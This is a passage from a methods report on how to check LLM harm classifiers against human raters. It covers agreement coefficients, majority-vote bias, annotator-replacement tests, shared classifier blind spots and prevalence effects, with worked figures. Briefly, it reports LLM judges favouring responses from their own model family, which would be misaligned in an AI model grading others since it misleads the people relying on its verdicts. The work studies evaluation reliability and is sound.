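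Human raters and LLMs should also answer the same question in the same form. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared LLMs with human labels from an existing dataset, where people had answered yes or no about five kinds of problem and a conversation counted as unsafe if any applied. The LLMs gave a single score from 1 to 5 for all five together, partly because GPT-3.5 often misformatted separate answers. The researchers then had to convert the scores to yes or no, and GPT-3.5 needed a different cut-off from the other models. Each such conversion can add disagreement.

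Most instructions need a trial run. Reese and colleagues tried their criteria on three cases that they kept out of the main study, then rewrote the criteria that people disagreed on. The classifier also needs separate trial cases, because if researchers revise its instructions until it matches the validation labels, agreement on those labels will overstate how well it does elsewhere. The human raters should work without seeing the classifier's answers.

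### Why a single alpha for everyone hides the classifier's errors

If three people and a classifier go into one alpha calculation, half of the pairs compare people only with one another, which can hide a weak classifier. Suppose that any two of the people disagree on 4% of outputs, that the classifier disagrees with each of them on 14%, and that expected disagreement is 0.32, which corresponds to about 20% harmful labels. Treating expected disagreement as the same for every comparison gives these results:

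| Raters compared | Observed disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The three pairs of people | 4% | 1 − 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.875 |
| The three classifier–human pairs | 14% | 1 − 0.14 / 0.32 = 0.56 |
| All six pairs together | 9% | 1 − 0.09 / 0.32 = 0.72 |

The combined figure of 0.72 measures neither how well the people agree with one another nor how well the classifier agrees with them. Four raters would also get 0.72 if each pair disagreed on 9% of outputs, and the classifier would then be no worse than the people.

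Adding human raters raises combined alpha even if the classifier stays the same. With *k* human raters, the classifier is in 2 / (*k* + 1) of the pairs of raters, or 18% with ten. At the same rates of disagreement, combined alpha would be 0.77 with five human raters and 0.82 with ten.

When researchers calculate the two alphas separately, they should also report the classifier's agreement with each rater, because the average can hide large differences. In their first study, Huang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.71 when they pooled the classifier's comparisons with all six raters, but its kappa with individual raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. The rater at 0.43 had a kappa of 0.70 with the other person who labelled the same responses, so that rater's judgements were not simply eccentric.

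### Why a majority vote is an easier target

Many studies measure how well the classifier agrees with the raters' majority label, then compare that with how well individual raters agree with each other. This favours the classifier, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes.

Take three people who are each right about 90% of outputs and whose errors are independent. With two possible labels, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

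0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The majority is right when all three people are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Now add a classifier that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It matches the majority on

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.878

of outputs, or about 88%. The classifier is exactly as good as each person, yet 88% against 82% makes it look six points better.

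In *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), three experts labelled 100 responses as safe or unsafe and, separately, as practical or impractical for someone who wanted to cause harm. The LLM matched the experts' majority on 90% of the safety labels, while the experts agreed with one another on 82%. For practicality, the figures were 94% and 77.33%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the LLM is a reliable substitute for the experts because its agreement was higher than theirs.

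On safety, the experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, as in the worked example, so an equally good classifier would be expected to match their majority about 88% of the time. The LLM matched it 90% of the time, with a confidence interval of 83% to 95%, which includes 88%.

The published percentages also allow a check that does not assume independent errors. With three raters and two labels, the experts either all agree on a response or split two to one, so average agreement of 82% means that they were unanimous on 73 responses and split on 27. The average expert therefore agreed with the majority on 73 + 27 × 2/3 = 91 responses, one more than the LLM. This comparison slightly favours the experts, because their own votes helped to form the majority. A fair benchmark for the LLM is somewhere between 82% and 91%, and the data do not show that the LLM is better than an expert at judging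 safety.

The practicality result is better supported. The LLM's agreement was 94%, with an interval of 89% to 98%, while the same calculations give 84% for an equally good classifier with independent errors and 89% for the average expert. However, one label dominated Golchin and Wetter's data, which makes high percent agreement weak evidence.

Correlations have the same problem, because an average of several ratings contains less individual noise than a single rating. In *AnswerCarefully* (2025), which presents a dataset for making Japanese LLMs safer, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.68 with the average of three people when it had reference answers to consult. Pairs of people correlated at 0.56 to 0.70, and the paper treats the two ranges as almost the same level. If each pair correlated at 0.63, the middle of their range, a fourth equally good person would correlate at about 0.73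 with the average of the three, which is higher than GPT-4's correlations.

A high coefficient with the majority label is also not, by itself, evidence of human-level performance. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes GPT-4o as comparable to human experts after it reached an average kappa of 0.79 with majority labels on model responses. Individual experts might have reached 0.70 or 0.90 against the same labels.

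### Studies that compare individuals with individuals

Huang and colleagues compare the classifier's agreement with individual raters to the agreement between pairs of raters. In their first study, the classifier, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.71 with individual raters, and the raters had a kappa of 0.76 with one another. They describe the classifier as about as consistent with people as people are among themselves, which is fair given these two values.

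Their second study took 20 responses for each of the benchmark's nine requirements. The overall gap was slightly wider, at 0.65 against 0.73, and it varied greatly between requirements. These are six of the nine:

| What the response must avoid | Kappa between people | Kappa between classifier and people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal experiences | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Claims to have emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 |
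| Imitation of casual human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Hooks to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Deference to the user's mistakes | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 |

On the first three, the classifier agreed with individual people more often than they agreed with each other, but on flattery it agreed with them much less often. Each row covers only 20 responses, so one changed label can shift agreement between people by five percentage points. The flattery result is more convincing than a single row would normally be, because two other LLMs also agreed poorly with people. People agreed with each other on 90% of the flattery labels, while all three LLMs agreed with them on only 65% to 70%. Flattery was also one of the three requirements that the tested models violated most often, so these errors affect a large part of the benchmark's overall result.

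The choice of classifier also made a large difference. In the second study, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.59, while GPT-5.4 reached only 0.44 overall and 0.18 on conversation hooks. Yet the ranking of the tested models hardly changed when either classifier replaced Claude Opus 4.6. A classifier can therefore be good enough to rank models even if its individual labels, and the violation rates based on them, are doubtful.

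Reese and colleagues had 64 chatbot responses labelled on seven yes-or-no criteria, for 448 labels per rater. Kappa with the human reference labels, averaged over 25 runs of each model, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three LLMs reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

This comparison should favor the LLMs, because the reference labels were the two raters' agreed verdicts. Discussion should have removed some of the raters' individual mistakes, making the agreed labels easier to match than either rater's own. The best LLM still did not reach the 0.80 agreement between the two raters.

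Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across models and criteria. Gemini agreed perfectly with the reference labels on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, which a reader can usually settle by looking for the suggestion. The vote of three LLMs had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response encouraged or elaborated on a delusion, which is a much more abstract question and arguably closer to the harm the study is about. An overall kappa of 0.75 would be a poor reason to trust the labels on that criterion.

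### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a classifier can replace human raters, which an agreement coefficient alone does not settle. They estimate that the test needs 50 to 100 labelled items, and it requires at least three human raters.

1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people whose label that person matches, and the same share for the LLM.
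2. Whoever has the higher share wins the item. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate how often the LLM wins or ties and how often the person does. Test whether the LLM's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of LLM labels.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several related tests.
5. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

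Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because their labels cost the most to replace.

The test improves on a bare coefficient by measuring the LLM and the excluded person against the same target, which removes the advantage that a majority vote gives the LLM, and by accounting for sampling error. It also produces a figure for comparing LLMs, the average probability that an LLM does as well as or better than a randomly chosen person. An LLM that always gave the majority label would score 1, so the measure can show when an LLM is better than the individual raters.

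On MT-Bench, where raters compare chatbot conversations, GPT-4o did not succeed against any of the three experts, even though it matched the majority label 68% of the time and pairs of experts agreed only 66% of the time. On a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, it succeeded against three of the four experts, even though it matched the majority on only 63% of items and pairs of experts agreed on 69%. That dataset had about 640 items per expert, compared with 82 for MT-Bench, and more items make it easier to show that a shortfall is within the margin.

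The size of the margin needs particular care for harm labels. With two labels and three people, the test examines how often the excluded person agrees with the other two, minus how often the classifier does. In the earlier example, people agreed with one another on 96% of outputs and the classifier agreed with them on 86%, a difference of 0.10. With 100 outputs and the margin for experts, that classifier passes against all three people, even though its alpha with them is 0.56 and theirs with one another is 0.875. It would fail with a margin of 0.1.

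A more serious weakness is that when harm is rare, a program can pass the test without detecting any of it. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are harmful and all three people label every output correctly. A program that always answers "harmless" agrees with them on 95%, so the difference is 0.05, and the program passes even with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which most harm benchmarks would need.

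Omar and colleagues, who include all three developers of the earlier test, base their newer test on alpha. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and compares the alpha of the mixed panel with that of the all-human panel. It repeats this many times on resampled items to measure uncertainty. The LLM passes if the data show that the mixed panel's disagreement (1 minus alpha) is less than 10% above the all-human panel's. Unlike the earlier test, this one works when different people label different items.

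This version rejects both of the doubtful classifiers. In the example with 4% and 14% disagreement, replacing one person with the classifier lowers alpha from 0.875 to 0.67, and the allowed loss is 0.0125. The program that always answers "harmless" lowers alpha from 1 to 0.48, and the allowed loss is zero. The test still compares pooled alphas, but the difference between the all-human alpha and the mixed alpha shows the classifier's effect.

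Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. Even when each LLM used its best prompting method, LLMs passed in only 95 of 201 combinations. No LLM passed on a hate-speech dataset. Results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of labelling is little reason to expect a pass on another.

Both tests depend on good human raters. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make an LLM look better by comparing it with careless raters, and they ask researchers to also publish the agreement among the human raters. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2. In their simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once that alpha fell below 0.1.

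### When people really disagree about harm

Human raters disagree partly because of carelessness or unclear instructions, and partly because they have different views of what is harmful. This report has so far counted both as error. The DICES dataset was built to study the differences in views. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 112 crowd workers from a range of racial and gender groups each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with Google's LaMDA chatbot.

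In 2024, Movva and colleagues compared LLMs with individual people by correlating each LLM's and each person's verdicts with the same measure, the share of all 112 human raters who had called a conversation unsafe. GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts had a correlation of 0.59, at the 81st percentile of the human raters. GPT-4o was at the 52nd percentile and GPT-3.5 at the 34th. This is much better evidence of human-level labelling than a comparison between majority agreement and pairwise agreement, although it measures agreement with an average opinion.

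GPT-4 was stricter than the human raters about bias and more lenient about advice. It called 27 conversations safe that most raters had called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It called another 21 unsafe that most raters had called safe, and 15 of those involved a biased statement that most raters did not find harmful or a chatbot that failed to object to one. Better instructions might reduce these disagreements, but someone would first have to decide whether a chatbot should give that kind of advice at all.

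A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. If 60 of 112 raters call a conversation unsafe, the reference label is the same as if all 112 had. A classifier that labels the conversation safe is counted as wrong in both cases, even though it agrees with 52 raters in the first. Reporting agreement separately for conversations with unanimous and divided ratings would show how many of the classifier's apparent errors occur where raters disagree.

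An LLM can also agree well with raters overall but poorly with some groups of them. Movva and colleagues found no significant differences in how well GPT-4 matched ten groups defined by race and gender, but their confidence intervals were too wide to rule out important differences. Omar and colleagues also used DICES-350, with models available in 2026. Four of the 11 LLMs they tested on text showed acceptable agreement with the full pool of raters, but only one of the four, Gemma 3 12B, also did so within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 did not show acceptable agreement with Latinx raters, though this does not establish that they agree less with Latinx raters than with other groups.

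Even the passes on this dataset are weak evidence. Human alpha was only 0.20, and the test allowed a loss of 0.08, or 40% of that agreement. With a large enough sample, an LLM could pass even if its alpha with individual people was only slightly above 0.08.

Omar and colleagues also describe a stricter version for studies meant to preserve a range of views, in which an LLM fails if it makes the panel either less or more consistent than the people were. A classifier that always gave the majority label would do very well on the original test but could fail this one, because it would remove the disagreement the study is meant to measure. Both versions use a single LLM label per item. Omar and colleagues leave it to later work to compare the spread of an LLM's repeated labels with the spread of human opinion.

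Another approach is to let raters say that an output has no single right label. *IndicSafe* has an "ambiguous" label besides safe, unsafe and refusal. Kappa between GPT-4o and the human labels was 0.64, and rose to 0.67 when confusions such as "ambiguous" for "unsafe" counted as partial agreement. The paper takes this as a sign that many disagreements concern borderline cases. But the rise is small, and most of the shortfall from perfect agreement remains.

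An "ambiguous" label does not distinguish a rater who cannot decide from one who thinks both answers are reasonable. A study can identify the second kind of rater by asking raters to mark every label they would accept. Suppose both labels are defensible for 20 of 100 outputs, and raters who must choose one label call those 20 "harmful" while the classifier calls them "harmless". Percent agreement would be at most 80%, even if the classifier made no mistakes on the other 80 outputs. If raters marked every acceptable label, researchers could calculate alpha on the outputs with one acceptable label and report how many have two. Counting any acceptable label as correct would not be enough on its own, because vague instructions would lead raters to accept both labels more often, which would make every classifier look better.

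The benchmark must still calculate a harmful rate from these outputs. In this example, counting the disputed outputs as harmful rather than harmless raises the rate by 20 percentage points, which may be more than the difference between two tested models. The benchmark's developers therefore need to decide how to count such outputs before they compare models, and to put the same rule in the instructions for both the human raters and the classifier.

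## Checking whether the raters are independent

Two raters may agree because an output is harmful, because one copied the other, or because both made the same mistake. An agreement coefficient can be the same in all three cases, so researchers need to know whether the raters were independent before they can interpret it. Independence here means two different conditions.

### Two meanings of independence

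Raters are procedurally independent if they label the outputs without seeing or influencing one another's labels. This is one of Hayes and Krippendorff's conditions for reliability data, and researchers can meet it through the study's design.

Two raters' errors are statistically independent if, among outputs with the same true label, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. For example, if one classifier misses 20% of harmful outputs and another misses 30%, and their errors are independent, both should miss 6% of them. No study design can guarantee independence, because raters who never communicate may still have learned the same mistaken rule.

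Discussions of Cohen's kappa use "independent observers" in a third sense, as the baseline for chance agreement. Competent raters are never independent in this sense because they respond to the same outputs.

Which condition matters depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Usual evidence | Independence required |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters with the same instructions would give similar labels | Alpha, Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa or Cohen's kappa between raters | Procedural |
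| The classifier's labels are right | Alpha, kappa, sensitivity or specificity against human reference labels | Procedural, and errors in the reference labels unrelated to the classifier's |
| A label is right because several classifiers agree on it | Unanimity, a majority vote, or any coefficient among the classifiers | Both kinds, among all the classifiers |

In the second row, the comparison understates the classifier's accuracy if the people and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, because each human mistake usually counts against the classifier. It overstates the accuracy if they make the same mistakes.

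In every row, AC1 requires the extra assumption that guesses match only half the time. If two classifiers guess the same way on difficult outputs, AC1 counts most of those matches as real agreement.

### Two classifiers with the same blind spot

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 responses, and careful human raters label 100 of them harmful. In 40 of the 100, the tested model apologises and then does what the user asked. Classifiers A and B both mistake the apology for a refusal, so they miss all 40.

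This kind of shared error is realistic. *Safer or Luckier?* asked 11 LLMs to pick the safer of two responses that were identical except that one began with an apology. Nine of them, from four model families, favoured the version with the apology, by a net 39 to 97 percentage points.

Each classifier catches 57 of the other 60 harmful responses and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones. These remaining errors fall on different responses, which gives the following table:

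| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| A: harmless | 8 | 930 | 938 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

The two classifiers use 124 harmful and 1,876 harmless labels and disagree on 16 responses, so

α = 1 − 1,999 × 16 / (124 × 1,876) = 0.86

Each classifier's alpha with the human labels is only 0.68, and its sensitivity is 57%. Both classifiers label 6.2% of items as harmful when 10% are harmful.

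Now suppose the 40 responses were harmless, perhaps because the tested model apologised and then offered only general safety advice. A and B give the same labels as before, so the table and the alpha of 0.86 do not change. But each classifier now catches 57 of 60 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 95%. Nobody could distinguish the two situations using only the classifiers' agreement, however many responses they labelled.

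Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that can distinguish them, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It uses the same formula as kappa, with different definitions of observed and expected agreement. They define it for multiple-choice questions. Observed agreement, *c*ₒ, is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own output probabilities. Expected agreement, *c*ₑ, is the same probability for two unrelated models that are right equally often and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If the models give only a harmful or harmless label, *c*ₒ is percent agreement and

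*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two accuracies. In this form, CAPA is the same as an older measure called error consistency. Its chance level depends on how often the raters are right, whereas kappa's depends on how often they use each label. The calculation therefore needs trusted labels for at least a sample of the outputs.

In the first situation, A and B are each right on 95.2% of the responses, so *c*ₑ is 0.909 and the measure is (0.984 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) = 0.82. In the second, each is right on 99.2%, and the measure is −0.01.

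A single figure for all responses can still be misleading when harmful ones are rare. Suppose that A and B each miss 43 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly flag 5 of the 900 harmless ones, but that their errors are unrelated among responses with the same true label. They would both miss about 18 of the harmful responses by chance, and the measure would be about 0.36, only because both classifiers are much worse on harmful responses than on harmless ones. On the harmful responses alone, the measure would be 0, compared with 0.88 for the shared blind spot. Researchers should therefore calculate it separately for harmful and harmless responses.

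### How harm classifiers lose their independence

Developers may train a classifier on labels from the same group of people who later label the validation sample. Even if no output appears in both sets, the classifier has learned the group's habits, including its mistakes. If the group always labels violent fiction harmless, for example, the classifier will probably do the same, and their shared mistakes will raise the agreement score. To check for this, researchers can have a second group label part of the sample using only the written instructions. If the classifier agrees much better with the first group than with the second, and raters agree with each other equally well within each group, the difference probably reflects the first group's habits. The agreement with the second group is the better figure to report, since Hayes and Krippendorff require raters of a kind that others could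 find elsewhere.

Showing raters the classifier's verdict before they label an output breaks procedural independence. A rater who is unsure may accept the verdict, and the resulting agreement is partly the classifier's agreement with itself. Hiding the verdict prevents this. If a study has already shown it to raters, researchers can measure the effect by randomly assigning new outputs to be labelled with or without it. If raters match the classifier on 95% of outputs when they see the verdict and on 85% when they don't, only the 85% figure is evidence about the classifier.

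Even when raters cannot see a classifier's verdict, it can still affect the comparison by determining which outputs they label. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only the responses that one classifier, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of work, but nobody labelled the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so the labels cannot show whether other classifiers miss them too.

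Relabelling only the disputed outputs, as the reviewers for *AI Security Leaderboard* did, has a similar limitation. In the example, someone reviewing the 16 responses on which A and B disagree would find none of the 40 that both missed. A random sample of 100 from the 930 responses that both called harmless would contain about four of those 40, with only about a 1% chance of containing none. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a related remedy to fact-checking, where several LLMs may accept the same false claim. When the risk of a shared mistake is high, it sends accepted claims for checking against evidence.

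Several runs of one model count as one rater. *Safer or Luckier?* found that repeated runs with the randomness switched off changed between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts, depending on the model. Even GPT-4 Turbo, the least stable model, gave the same verdict on about 94% of comparisons, far more often than any of the models agreed with people. Treating three such runs as three raters would produce a high alpha that measures only the model's stability. Researchers should combine the runs into one label per output before comparing raters, and report the share of changed verdicts separately. They should do the same when they run one model with reworded instructions.

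Different classifiers can also learn the same mistakes from the same training data, or one can learn them from another, as when the HarmBench classifier trained on data generated by GPT-4. Developers often do not disclose their training data, so it is more practical to look for shared errors than for shared sources. One warning sign is that classifiers agree with one another more than with the human labels, as A and B do in the example. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern, along with correlated errors, in models that grade text against a rubric, even across different kinds of models and vendors. The pattern does not prove shared training data, and the study could not separate that explanation from others, such as unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters. If the errors overlap, replacing one of the classifiers is more useful than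 adding another with the same weakness.

### When a classifier grades its own model family

A classifier may also be lenient towards models from its own family. A low harmful rate for those models is not enough to show this, because they may actually be safer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem with four families of open models, each of which judged pairs of responses from all four. The judges chose the better response rather than labelling harm.

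Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's responses and found that all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others instead gave an apparent bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, but these scores mostly reflected the quality of the responses, with which they correlated at 0.95.

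A comparison of harmful rates also has to allow for some classifiers being stricter than others. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of outputs from its own family and 16% of outputs from other families, while a classifier unrelated to any of the tested models flags 14% and 18%. The unrelated classifier also flags the family less often, by 4 points, so only 2 points of the first classifier's 6-point gap could be favouritism. If people have labelled a sample from every family, it is simpler to check whether the classifier misses more harm in its own family's outputs.

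Tests on harm benchmarks have shown little sign of the problem so far, though some are weak. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, recalculated its results using one judge at a time. It found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards models from their own family, except with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its least stable judge.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests LLMs as mental health counsellors, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to relabel counselling turns that GPT-4o-mini had labelled for harm. The researchers expected favouritism by GPT-4o-mini to raise agreement on OpenAI models, and found 60% agreement on GPT-3.5 and 62% on Gemini 2.5. This does not rule out favouritism, because if GPT-4o-mini labelled harmful GPT-3.5 turns as harmless and Gemini Flash Lite did not, the two would agree less on GPT-3.5. Agreement this low is a reason to doubt the labels in any case.

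Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which estimates bias in general response scores, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Using a classifier from another model family is a sensible precaution but may not be enough. Goel and colleagues had nine LLMs mark 39 models' exam answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, and the effect remained after controlling for accuracy.

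### The effective number of judges

Some benchmarks use a panel of LLMs and take the majority verdict. If the panel's members make the same mistakes, it contains less information than its size suggests. The usual way to express this is the effective number of judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. To calculate *r*, researchers compare each judge's labels with trusted labels, score each error as 1 and each correct label as 0, and average the correlation between two judges' scores over all pairs of judges.

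The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance *v* and are unrelated, the average of *k* judges has variance *v*/*k*. A correlation of *r* between the judges' errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The effective number is how many unrelated judges would give an average with the same variance. It equals *k* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1. In the first situation, classifiers A and B have an *r* of 0.82, so their effective number is 1.1.

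As judges are added, the effective number approaches 1/*r*. If *r* stays at 0.4, no panel can be worth more than 2.5 judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven families. The task was natural language inference, not harm labelling. Each judge decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common answer counted as correct. The judges' average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. On two related datasets, the figures were 2.35 and 2.48.

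Some of this correlation could arise because certain items are hard for everyone. Kohli therefore simulated judges with the same error rates as the real panel for each correct answer and level of difficulty, but with independent votes. The simulated majority would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent voting would produce fewer than one such item. When the real judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

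Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges, made by running five open models with two sets of instructions each. The judges chose the better of two responses, which is again not a harm-labelling task. The main estimate uses 1,133 pairs that all ten judged. The average error correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Alpha was only 0.20 even though the errors were correlated, so low agreement does not mean that errors are independent.

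The higher effective number does not make this the better panel. On a subset of 400 pairs, its members were right only 63% of the time on average. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time, but the few errors they made overlapped much more:

| Panel | Task | *r* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine LLMs (Kohli) | Relation between two sentences | 0.391 | 2.18 |
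| Five open models, two sets of instructions each (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two responses | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two responses | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| The same three frontier models | Better of two responses, from a safety dataset | 0.60 | 1.37 |

Goel and colleagues had already found a similar trend across 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Replacing weak classifiers with stronger ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing classifiers.

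Hossain and colleagues list harm labelling as a use that still needs testing. The closest evidence is in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), in which 32 LLMs labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. Measured against the majority of at least 50 human labels per comment, the panel was equivalent to 1.68 independent judges, which implies an *r* of about 0.58. The comments were written by people, not by a model being tested. The sample also contained equal numbers from five bands of human opinion, from comments that few people called toxic to comments that nearly everyone did, so it included many borderline cases. LLMs that are all slightly stricter than people, or all slightly more lenient, would make the same errors on these cases. A typical benchmark may have fewer of them.

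The effective number can also hide a group of judges that make the same errors, because it depends on the average correlation. Hossain and colleagues created such a case by reversing the correct labels on up to 20% of response pairs, chosen so that judges with a strong preference for one position supported the wrong answer. The average correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority vote had become less reliable. Researchers should also look at the correlation between each pair of judges and check which outputs several judges get wrong.

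Shared errors also affect significance tests. A panel of ten that labels 100 outputs produces 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses on samples of 100 pairs. For one category, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

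### Whether varied panels still help

There is some evidence that a better-chosen, more varied panel would contain more information than these. *Safer or Luckier?* used a jury of three models, chosen partly because two of them had opposite biases, one towards the first response in a pair and the other towards the second. The jury's majority vote was less sensitive to irrelevant features than those of the other juries tested, and it agreed with people about as well as the best single model, or better. It remained sensitive to apologies, however, because two of the three models favoured apologetic responses when tested alone, and a majority vote could not cancel that bias.

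Li, Yu and Li found that panels of the five or seven most accurate judges were never the best choice. Replacing one or two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and increased a related measure of the panel's effective size by 25% to 56%. The replacements were less accurate individually, but their mistakes overlapped less with those of the remaining members. Because the search covered thousands of possible panels, benchmark developers who use this method should confirm the gain on outputs that weren't used to choose the panel.

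Choosing judges from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93.

Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on the other two. This is consistent with earlier studies in which panels beat the average judge. A panel reduces the risk of picking a poor judge when researchers do not know which is best, but a validation study with human labels can identify a good one. Researchers should then use the panel only if it beats that judge on new outputs. A vote of three LLMs did not do so in the study by Reese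 and colleagues.

Harm classifiers can also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its four classifiers were nearly unanimous on several kinds of harmful request but still disagreed with the human labels. It also tested each classifier on responses that all the others had labelled wrongly. The published accuracies were between 17% and 30% on these responses, compared with mostly between 51% and 59% overall. Some of this drop may reflect a general tendency to label too much as harmful, and the sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it probably overstates how often classifiers fail together on ordinary outputs. Even so, these classifiers could not be relied on to correct one another.

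*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) relies on a majority vote to average out the failures of seven safety classifiers, although it describes some of their disagreements as systematic. Their Fleiss's kappa was only about 0.23. The paper keeps responses that no classifier flagged or that at least five did, and discards the rest. This removes visible disagreements but keeps every harmful response that all seven missed and labels it safe.

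A better approach is to treat the panel as a single rater and compare its verdicts with human labels on a random sample that includes unanimous cases. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle sound and images, comes close. Three people labelled 500 responses, sampled in proportion across models and input types, and their majority labels had a kappa of 0.82 with the majority verdict of five LLMs. For the harmful label, kappa was 0.78. Because both figures are based on the panel's verdict, they reflect mistakes that the five LLMs share with one another, but not any that they also share with the three people.

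## Reading the coefficient when harmful outputs are rare

A classifier can make errors at the same rates on two benchmarks and still get an alpha of 0.85 on one and 0.24 on the other, simply because the proportion of harmful outputs differs. A set of successful attacks and a sample of ordinary traffic can easily differ that much, so readers of a published coefficient need to know how much of it is due to the classifier and how much to the mix of outputs.

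### How alpha depends on prevalence

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 against the reference labels, and that neither changes with prevalence. Write *s* for sensitivity, *t* for specificity and *v* for prevalence. The classifier labels a share *q* of the outputs harmful and disagrees with the reference labels on a share *D*ₒ:

*q* = *sv* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *v*)

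*D*ₒ = (1 − *s*)*v* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *v*)

The average share of harmful labels is *p* = (*v* + *q*) / 2. In a large sample, expected disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

For this classifier, *D*ₒ is 0.05 + 0.05*v* and *p* is 0.025 + 0.925*v*. At a prevalence of 1%, observed disagreement is 0.0505, expected disagreement is 0.0662 and alpha is 0.24. The table gives the results for 10,000 outputs at three levels of prevalence.

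| | 50% harmful | 5% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 4,500 | 450 | 90 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs wrongly flagged | 250 | 475 | 495 |
| Harmless outputs correctly passed | 4,750 | 9,025 | 9,405 |
| Percent agreement | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Alpha | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| AC1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 95% | 49% | 15% |

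Percent agreement is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of harmful and harmless outputs. It rises here as harmful outputs become rarer because the classifier's specificity is higher than its sensitivity. If sensitivity were higher, percent agreement would fall.

Precision falls because the classifier catches only 90 harmful outputs instead of 4,500, while the number of harmless outputs, which produce the false alarms, nearly doubles. At 1% prevalence, the classifier raises more than five false alarms for each harmful output it catches.

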